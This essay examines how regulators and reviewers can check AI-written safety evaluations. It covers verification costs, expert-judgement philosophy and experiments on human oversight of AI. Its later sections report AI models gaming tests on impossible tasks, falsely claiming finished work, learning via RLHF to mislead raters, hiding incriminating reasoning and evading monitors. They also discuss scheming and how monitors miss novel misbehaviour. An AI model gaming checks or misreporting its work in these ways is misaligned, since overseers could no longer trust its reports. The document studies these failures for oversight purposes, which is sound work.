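Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, classify tasks by how well people can judge the results. *Crisp* tasks, such as sudoku, have clear criteria for success, while *fuzzy* tasks lack them and so require judgement. Hard-to-supervise tasks are a subset of fuzzy tasks.

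Adding reviewers can help with an ordinary fuzzy task, but it can make things worse on a hard-to-supervise one, where people tend to make the same mistake. If three reviewers judge a finding separately and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each reviewer's chance to 30 per cent, the majority will be right about 22 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

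The five kinds of error in the coating evaluation fall on different sides of these lines.

| Kind of error | Type of task | What the reviewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Crisp | The rat study exists or it doesn't. |
| Wrong calculation | Crisp | The inputs and the formula give only one answer. |
| Unsuitable method | Mostly fuzzy | A chemist has to judge whether water can stand in for oily food. Most chemists would probably agree. |
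| Omission | Crisp for hazards on a checklist, hard to supervise for others | The reviewer can tick off known hazards, but has no list of unknown ones. |
| Bad judgement of weight | Hard to supervise | No formula fixes how much forty related findings should count, and reviewers tend to treat them as separate. |

A program could check all 10,000 findings for the two clearly defined kinds of error, so the agency doesn't need to rely on a sample for those. The program would not catch the other three kinds.

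Preparation can make an error easier to detect by changing its type. If the agency requires manufacturers to test packaging for oily food with oil, a clerk can spot a test that used water because it breaks a rule. If the agency requires the evaluation to list the measurements behind each finding, a program can count how many findings depend on the same one and show that forty reassurances rest on a single measurement. Someone still has to judge how much that measurement is worth, and the list itself could be wrong. However, when an AI system invents a method that no chemist on staff has seen before, a fuzzy task may become a hard-to-supervise one.

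### What checking costs

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* summarises an economic model by Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of the University of California, Los Angeles, which compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In the model, the cost of automating falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying changes slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The range of work that AI systems can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check.

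Suppose an AI system produces a finding for $10 and a reviewer paid $50 an hour takes an hour to check it. The checked finding costs $60. If the AI system's price falls to $1, a checked finding still costs $51, so a 90 per cent cut in the cost of generation reduces the total by only 15 per cent. A checked finding goes from costing six times as much as an unchecked one to costing 51 times as much.

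Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to use unchecked work, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear some of the harm. They call the result a "Trojan horse", in which unverified work spreads through the economy and people treat it as reliable. A regulator can refuse to accept unchecked work from companies, but it also has a limited budget and faces the same trade-off in its own reviews.

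The model also includes a training problem. Verifying takes experience, which people gain in junior jobs, and AI is taking over some of the work in those jobs. Catalini calls this a "missing junior loop". The NRC is in a similar situation, where new staff may learn the work with AI tools while the specialists who learned without them retire.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking stays slow and human. Catalini, Hui and Wu call having AI check AI a "tempting shortcut", since two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Formal proof is an important exception. Lean checks a proof by fixed rules that don't depend on the system that wrote the proof, and the cost of producing proofs it can check has fallen very quickly. In mathematics, at least, the cost of verifying can therefore fall along with the cost of automating. The model fits better where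 an answer comes with nothing that can be checked mechanically, as with the forty related findings.

Nobody appears to have tested the model's predictions. Murray repeats some figures that fit the model. The accuracy of AI coding tools on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent in a year, and employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16 per cent. The coding figure, which newer systems have long since passed, measures only what AI can produce, and the fall in employment could have several causes. Neither figure measures how much effort checking takes. An agency could help fill this gap by recording, over several years, how many hours its reviewers spend on each finding and what share of real errors they notice.

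### Gaps within a single language model

Researchers studying language models use "generation–verification gap" more narrowly. They ask a model a question and record whether it answers correctly, then show the same model a proposed answer and ask whether it is correct. The gap favours verification if the model judges answers more accurately than it produces them.

Part of the gap between a model's score at judging answers and its score at producing them can come from guessing. Imagine a model that can correctly answer 40 of 100 factual questions. It is then shown one proposed answer to each question, half of them wrong. It judges 40 correctly from knowledge and guesses on the other 60, getting about 30 right by luck. It scores about 70, a gap of about 30 points, although it has the same knowledge in both tests. Any comparison of the two scores has to allow for guessing.

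Experiments with four families of open-source models suggest that some of the difference in difficulty between checking an answer and finding it is real. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and when they trained on other material, their ability to recognise it held up better than their ability to state it. Updating a fact could leave a model accepting both the old answer and the new one as correct. This would be a serious weakness in a regulator's checking tool, which might still approve findings that used a safe limit of 0.1 milligrams after the limit had dropped to 0.05.

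A model may also recognise a fault without explaining it. Saunders and colleagues studied models that wrote criticisms of summaries, and found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their criticisms. Such a model could give a finding a low score without usefully explaining what was wrong. An agency reviewer who could not judge the finding would then have nothing to follow up.

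These experiments compare how well a model judges answers with how well the same model writes them. A model that judges better than it writes might help check other models' work, provided that it doesn't share their mistakes. The result doesn't directly apply to an official who reads the finding, because the official may know none of the hundred facts and has to judge the answer on other grounds.

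## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

An official who cannot tell whether a finding is right can still ask whether its author is likely to be right. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether a person without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman takes up the modern version, asking how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other.

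Goldman's *novice* is a layperson who has no opinions in the field that they would trust, and who won't have time to become an expert before deciding. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of similar evidence about people who claim knowledge.

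| Evidence | How a novice might use it with human experts | A rough equivalent for the AI-written coating evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Watch which expert deals better with the other's objections | Put objections to the AI system and read its replies |
| Agreement of other experts | See how many others in the field take each side | Ask other AI systems the same question |
| Appraisals of the experts | Look at degrees, licences and professional standing | Look at test scores and other regulators' assessments of the system |
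| Interests and biases | Find out who pays each expert | Find out who chose the system and wrote its instructions |
| Track record | Check earlier claims that turned out true or false | Test the system on reviews that the agency has already settled |

The first two kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. A novice who can't follow a technical argument may favor the expert who replies more quickly and smoothly, and language models are good at replying that way. Goldman points out that agreement adds no evidence when a guru's followers merely repeat the guru's opinion. Agreement among AI systems trained on much the same text may be weak evidence for a similar reason.

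Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still check whether it happens when predicted. An agency can use a track record the same way, but only for questions like those in the record.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue and assessing the people who testify about it. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the people because training gives experts such an advantage in assessing the issue. A reviewer who approves an AI system's finding because the system has a good record has made a reasonable judgement about the system but hasn't checked the finding.

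C. Thi Nguyen is more pessimistic in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. He argues that in some fields, novices have a test of expertise that they can apply without being experts. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Other fields, which Nguyen calls *cognitive islands*, have no such test, and only an expert can recognise another expert. He thinks that moral and aesthetic judgement may be cognitive islands. Someone with poor judgement in such a field will tend to choose poor advisers, who will then make that judgement worse.

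Laboratories can test much of a safety evaluation, so most of it is not a cognitive island, meaning a subject in which people need expertise of their own to recognize other experts. Deciding how much weight to give forty related findings is closer to being one. An agency with nobody who weighs evidence well can't easily tell which outside adviser or AI system does, and it may prefer the one whose habits match its own.

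The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer more hope in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it competently with the people who do. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists but did not do their work himself. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, other physicists in the field could not reliably tell which answers were his.

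If Collins and Evans are right, a reviewer who has never produced a safety analysis alone could learn to judge one through long contact with people who have. But the test on Collins measured whether he could answer questions about a field convincingly, not whether he could find mistakes in new work. The reviewer also needs practitioners to learn from, and if AI systems do all the analyses, there may eventually be none. At the NRC, a new reviewer can still learn this way from the specialists who remain.

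Practitioners are not automatically good judges either. Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding to argue that non-specialists can't reliably judge specialist answers. Goldfarb and colleagues' company builds AI judges from expert opinion, so it has an interest in the value of that opinion. The finding also counts against specialists who get little feedback, such as a reactor reviewer who may spend thirty years approving analyses and never learn which of them were wrong.

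### Buying what one could not build

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. He expects similar failures to be the normal result when people pay for thinking they could not do themselves. The client may hire a fraud, or an expert may deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. The client may also never find out, and then trying again doesn't help because nobody knows what to fix.

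Jonathan Paulson, replying under the essay, objected that this "proves way too much". He argued that most office work is delegated thinking. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, nor could Boeing's chief executive design a plane, yet phones and planes work. Paulson's explanation is that people can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it.

Wentworth answered that delegation usually succeeds for other reasons. Sometimes the buyer could have done the job, or at least each piece of it. Sometimes the aim is only to look good to other non-experts. Often the product is standard, like a simple will, and needs little new thought. In medicine, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea when a colleague is doing badly. He guessed, without giving evidence, that Boeing's planes are "probably wildly suboptimal", though a passenger would mostly care whether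 the plane flies safely.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed three conditions for a buyer without expertise to succeed. Non-experts must be able to tell easily whether the project worked, the buyer must be able to offer a reward, and some team must be capable of doing the work. John F. Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to offer a prize for landing astronauts on the moon. Louis XV could have offered money and honours for a smallpox vaccine, but eighteenth-century medicine had no standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

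An example from the same discussion settles much of the dispute. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers and got a slow, faulty one. Simon Fischer pointed out that nobody needs to know how to code to notice that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to code to choose a competent developer. Paulson is right about faults that show up in use, and Wentworth is right about choosing whom to hire and about faults that stay hidden.

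Planes and phones are also a poor model for a regulator. An airline that could not design a plane relies on aviation authorities to have examined the parts it can't judge. Shops and consumers rely on the agency that approves the food coating in the same way, so when the agency buys an analysis it can't judge, there may be no later check.

Wentworth's remedy is for clients to learn more about the work, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. This is his opinion, not a measured result, but it is plausible for the errors in the coating evaluation. A reviewer who knows only that some substances dissolve better in oil than in water could question the water test without knowing how to run a better one.

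### Non-specialists with an AI assistant

Researchers began testing people's ability to supervise more knowledgeable AI systems before such systems were common. Bowman and colleagues used an experimental design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researchers choose a task on which an AI model knows more than the participants but less than specialists. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who only mark the results at the end.

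Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. If a method worked repeatedly under those conditions, people might have some reason to trust it later, when no specialist could check the answers.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with the model and using existing answer keys instead of specialists. One task used multiple-choice exam questions that often required specialist knowledge. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People who chatted with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

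The experiment was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions per person. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant on each task, which left four. On the exam questions, that person scored 84 per cent unaided, against 57 per cent for the other four, and beat the model. The exclusion made sense, because someone who already outperforms the model can't stand in for a supervisor who knows less than it does.

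Participants were short of time on the story questions, which anyone who read English well could have answered given half an hour, while the exam questions required training they didn't have. A gain on the story questions is useful evidence for an agency with overworked experts, but weak evidence about staff who lack the expertise.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain on the exam questions. Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. Conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the participant against 5.6 when the answer was wrong, and participants did best when they sent no messages.

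A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and their own unaided work, without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60. They will guess about 15 correctly and score about 55. The model gets 70 right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the questions. If the person copies the model's answers to the 60 questions instead of guessing, they score 40 + 0.7 × 60, or 82.

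The advantage disappears as the work gets harder for people. If the person knows only five answers, the same strategy scores 71.5, and if they know none, it scores 70, the same as the model alone. The person also adds less when the model is better. If the model gets 95 right, someone who knows 40 answers raises the score by only two points.

The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. People may talk longer about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern on the story questions, where participants rarely had relevant knowledge of their own. The gain there is therefore better evidence that people can get reliable information from a model.

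Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with a model before answering. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and the people it assisted 69 per cent. Another group, which also read an AI-written argument for each answer, did no better than the model.

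The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with a warning that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them test its answer.

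These participants could not have done the task unaided. Before they saw the model's answer, their average confidence in the correct option was equivalent to about 54 per cent, close to a coin toss. After their research, the group without the list got 74 per cent right and the group with it got 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, the freelancers did about as well as if they had accepted every answer.

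The participants' research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them somewhat to tell the two apart. But anyone who weighs evidence correctly should on average become less confident in false claims as they investigate. One participant said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". In a specialist field, a newcomer may find nothing against a wrong answer because they don't know where to look.

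The model's suggestions were not much help in finding the right place to look. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to assess the research questions it suggested for the 12 questions it got wrong. The specialists judged that, on average, 39 per cent of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the correct answer. The freelancers lacked the specialists' ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

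Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results apply to simple methods and two-option questions, and that expert judges might show less bias. They used an old model, but a better one would not necessarily make the judges better. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people working with an AI system usually did better than either alone if the people outperformed the system, but usually did worse than the system alone if it outperformed them.

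For an agency, the most useful part of this work may be the comparison between reviewing AI output and accepting it without review. If 95 per cent of an agency's findings are correct both before and after human review, the review has not improved accuracy. The agency can only tell whether review helps by recording both figures on cases where it knows the answers.

### Judges who could have done the task

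Studies in which human judgement clearly improves AI work tend to involve people who understand that work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), members of the public checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. They were not trained fact-checkers, but they could search the web. Individually, they judged 75.1 per cent of the sentences correctly, while an AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent correctly.

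Jain and colleagues ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed on that verdict as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62 per cent or lower, the AI fact-checker was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences, about 15 per cent of the total, and the AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3 per cent.

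They then tried nine kinds of AI help for people judging the difficult sentences. Only showing search results and quotations from the sources, without the AI system's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Participants who saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the quotations also did better when the AI verdict was right, but did no worse when it was wrong. Taking the majority vote of people who had seen the quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

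In a later round, people from the same pool, by then more practised, judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly unaided. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI system's reasoning, verdict and confidence score together made them less accurate.

The participants could do this task, and they improved with practice. Jain and colleagues knew that people did better than the AI system on the 280 sentences because skilled human raters had already judged every sentence. An agency without such judgments to compare against would not know which findings to send to its staff. If it does have competent staff, the study suggests showing them the sources first and the AI system's conclusion later or not at all. The AI system would still choose the sources, so it could leave out a crucial study.

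Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human checkpoints in complete social-science studies. In their main experiment, AI agents produced 200 studies from four large datasets, including Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty. In half the runs, the agents worked without interruption. In the other half, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Critical failures occurred in 72 per cent of the uninterrupted runs and 16 per cent of the runs with checkpoints.

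That comparison changes two things at once, so Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies to separate them, 20 for each combination.

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code for data and statistics | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Both measures seem to help. But with fixed programs in place, there were 4 failures with checkpoints and 7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

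The scoring also favours the checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person at the last checkpoint refused to approve a flawed paper, because the flaw had been contained. This makes sense for a regulator, whose job includes refusing approval. A serious flaw got through in 16 per cent of runs, but fewer than 84 per cent produced sound research, because some of the remaining runs ended in a refusal. In 35 per cent of the runs with checkpoints, the method for establishing cause and effect was not credible.

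In one run, AI agents tried to estimate how a rural health-insurance scheme in China affected inflammation in the body, by comparing rural and urban people before and after it began. To judge the result, the person at the final checkpoint had to know that this comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. A fixed program found that they were not, but early drafts of the paper played this down. The person refused to approve the paper.

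A trained economist would recognise that problem at once. Somebody without the training would have had a worrying number and a reassuring explanation of it, much like the freelancers who read about surgery. Zhu and colleagues don't measure how long the people at the checkpoints spent or what they looked at. They call the person in charge a principal investigator, which suggests a qualified researcher who could have done such a study alone. Three specialists with doctorates marked the results. The experiment is therefore evidence for putting competent people at the right points in a process, and the NRC could learn from it while it still has such people. It doesn't show that checkpoints work without competent staff.

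### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can do a task, but several people each know part of it. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease. They propose using such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

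One method needs questions with a fixed list of possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For every question, the organisers pick an answer at random and ask its specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organisers have the right answer; otherwise they know only that this option is wrong. They then count how often the AI system avoided the options that specialists had ruled out.

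An AI system that gives the right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A system that gives a wrong answer will sometimes choose it by accident. With four options there are three wrong ones, so a wrong answer matches the ruled-out option one time in three. If *A* is the system's accuracy, *K* the number of options and *q* the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*) ÷ (*K* − 1), which gives *A* = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

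Suppose each question has four options and the AI system avoids the ruled-out option on 90 per cent of questions. Its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. The organisers can work this out without knowing any of the right answers.

The estimate needs more questions than ordinary marking, because ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the right one. To be as precise, it needs 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ *A* times as many questions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is nearly four times as many for four options and 70 per cent accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore also combine the two kinds of marking where some right answers are available.

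Even a few mistakes by the specialists can make the accuracy estimate much too low. Suppose an AI system answers 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and one in twenty of the specialists' "no" answers wrongly rules out the correct option. The system would avoid the ruled-out option only about 92.3 per cent of the time, and the formula would put its accuracy at 77 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest using methods for noisy labels to deal with such errors. Their experiments tested the mathematics with judgements generated from questions with known answers, so they do not show how accurately real specialists rule out options.

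An agency could try the method on a narrower question than "is this coating safe?" For example, its AI system might have to work out whether an infection, a medicine, alcohol or a substance from the packaging caused abnormal liver results in each of many past studies. A virologist could rule out infection in a particular case without knowing which of the other causes was responsible. The agency could then estimate how often the system was right, though it still wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

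The panel would also have to be competent as a whole, since asking all four specialists about a case would reveal the answer. The method therefore suits an agency whose expertise is divided among many people better than one that has lost it. The right answer must also be on the list. If the real cause is a compound nobody thought to include, all four specialists could correctly say no, and the AI system's accuracy on those four options would mean very little.

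## Why might the remaining errors be the ones reviewers miss?

All reviewers have blind spots. For example, a panel of specialists who can only rule out wrong answers will miss a cause that nobody listed. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect AI mistakes to gather in these blind spots. If the mistakes were spread evenly across a subject, only some would fall there, and the ones reviewers caught would be a rough guide to the ones they missed.

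Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Under one leading proposal, today's AI systems would do much of this research for the next, more capable generation. This work would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new system is to be *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer would deploy the new system, which would then help assess its successor.

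Bowkis and colleagues assume that the systems doing this research are not trying to deceive anyone. They argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong, because producing it involves several tasks that are hard to supervise.

### Training for approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training discourages mistakes that raters notice, but not ones they miss.

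Suppose an AI system's first 1,000 findings contain 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the 80 obvious ones and 10 per cent of the 20 subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. Training then removes exactly the kinds of error they found, and the next 1,000 findings contain 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. The same reviewers now find about 9 and miss 17.

The system has improved, but the number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 88 per cent and the number they miss by only 35 per cent, so anyone who judges the system by the errors found will overrate it. The reviewers' detection rate has dropped from 74 to about 35 per cent, although they work exactly as before.

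In that example, training only filters out the errors reviewers notice. It would be worse if the system also learned to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer-science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

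Participants judged output from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version they were seeing. They approved more of the output after RLHF, including far more of the wrong answers, although the model was hardly more accurate.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
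|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The student programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, 558 seconds against 540, so they had not become lazier. But the later programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the later program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, against 58.3 per cent for the earlier program. In the reading task, the later model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model improved at the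 task and misled people far less often.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut each story so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story. The main model could therefore learn to make its answers sound right, but not to answer correctly.

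When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return, so it may also have depended on the older model. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

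In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software often shortens long texts. They say they withheld the passage from one reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues write there that they would be somewhat surprised if similar shortening explained most of the effect on the programming task.

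Chandna and colleagues seem right that a developer would normally let its raters and models see the story. But some raters are in the position Wen and colleagues describe. A reviewer who can't interpret liver data is much like a reward model without the story, and a system that learns from that reviewer's approval may learn mainly what sounds convincing. An agency buying an AI system should ask what its raters could see, how long they had, and whether they could have done the task.

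### Mistakes that no colleague would make

People who check a colleague's work tend to look for mistakes they might make themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make different ones. In their example, an AI agent designs a test of whether another system is scheming and names the file *scheming_test.py*. If the other system sees the name, it may recognise the test and behave accordingly. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer who carefully checks the design and the statistics may never look at it, though the mistake is easy to fix once noticed.

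OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how well an automated reviewer handles unfamiliar problems. The reviewer is a model that reads records of AI coding agents' work and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. People mainly review the records it rates 3 or 4. On 21 real records that staff had rated 3, the model gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6 per cent of its readings.

OpenAI then deleted the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and ran it again, to test how it would handle a new kind. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Under the usual procedure, people would probably not have looked at most of them. OpenAI was already adding checks for unusual cases with lower ratings. An agency that screens AI-written findings against a list of past human mistakes could also miss new kinds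 of error.

Reviewers would also miss errors in arguments they can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues warn that there may be such arguments, which might rely on concepts that people don't have, but they give no current example.

The volume of AI-written work adds to the problem, because more findings bring more errors and leave reviewers less time to check each finding. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about AI systems devising the measures people use to judge later work. If an AI system wrote a flawed formula for ranking factories by risk, every inspection plan that used it would inherit the flaw.

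### Ten studies with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that the next AI system is not scheming. Together the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong too.

Suppose ten studies test the food coating for liver damage in rats, each in a different laboratory with different animals. A harmless coating passes such a study 90 per cent of the time and a harmful one 30 per cent. The agency initially considers harm and safety equally likely. Each pass is three times as likely if the coating is harmless, so ten independent passes multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The chance that the coating is harmful falls to about 1 in 59,000.

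Now suppose that all ten studies assume that rats break the substance down as people do, and that there is a one in ten chance that this is false. If it is false, the rats escape harm that people would suffer, and even a harmful coating passes 90 per cent of the time. The chances of ten passes are then:

- harmless coating: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- harmful coating: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A harmless coating is now only about ten times as likely as a harmful one to pass all ten studies, so the chance of harm is about 1 in 11. Another ninety studies of the same kind would hardly change that. Testing the assumption would be far more useful. If experiments on human liver cells reduced the doubt about it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of harm would fall to about 1 in 100.

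A program that counts how many findings use the same measurement would not catch this, because the ten studies share no measurement. Perhaps none of them states the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues list several ways such links arise. AI systems may share training data and inherit the same biases, human reviewers may share biases of their own, and studies may share methods. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 45 pairs among ten studies to about 50 million among 10,000 findings, and some links appear only in larger groups.

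An agency could ask an AI system to pick out the few studies that matter most, which would leave fewer links to consider, but the agency would then be relying on the system's judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues also point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another and to calculate their combined weight. Such a network can include the assumption about rats only if somebody has thought of it.

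### Claims of finished work

Developers can measure one kind of misleading output directly by setting impossible tasks, since any claim to have completed one honestly must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. According to the website All Things How, a prompt against cheating cut the rate to 12.5 per cent. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had the same default rate, but the prompt lowered it only to 37.5 per cent. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates as 37.5 per cent by default and 20 per cent with the prompt.

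OpenAI's models have shown similar behaviour. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports that, in tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, against 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. In simulations based on real coding work at the company, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. Nearly all the misbehaviour in those simulations was minor, and the rate of serious cases was 0.01 per cent for both models.

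OpenAI reports better results for its newer flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test did not measure false claims of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

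OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it, to stress that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers instructed it to. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to see, though Astra also did better on tests that looked at its actions.

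An agency could cheaply copy the method of setting impossible tasks, although such tasks don't show how often a system overstates its work on ordinary ones. Staff could remove the concentration of a substance in food from a file, then ask the AI system to use that file to calculate how much of the substance people swallow. A clerk could then see whether the system reported that the concentration was missing or made up a number.

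All of this can happen without a system intending to deceive. A deceptive system could choose errors its reviewers would miss and behave well whenever it recognised a test, so a good record on past cases would be weaker evidence of its reliability. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside.

### How much of this applies to a regulator?

Even in alignment research, the argument applies mainly to work that is hard to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that automated researchers made progress on ten known failures, as measured by public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. It warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A regulator, too, can score only some of its work.

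Unfamiliar mistakes and the volume of AI output should affect a regulator in almost the same way as a research laboratory, because a long AI-written licensing submission can contain such mistakes on any page. Shared assumptions are also a problem for regulators, especially if the applicant and the agency use related AI systems.

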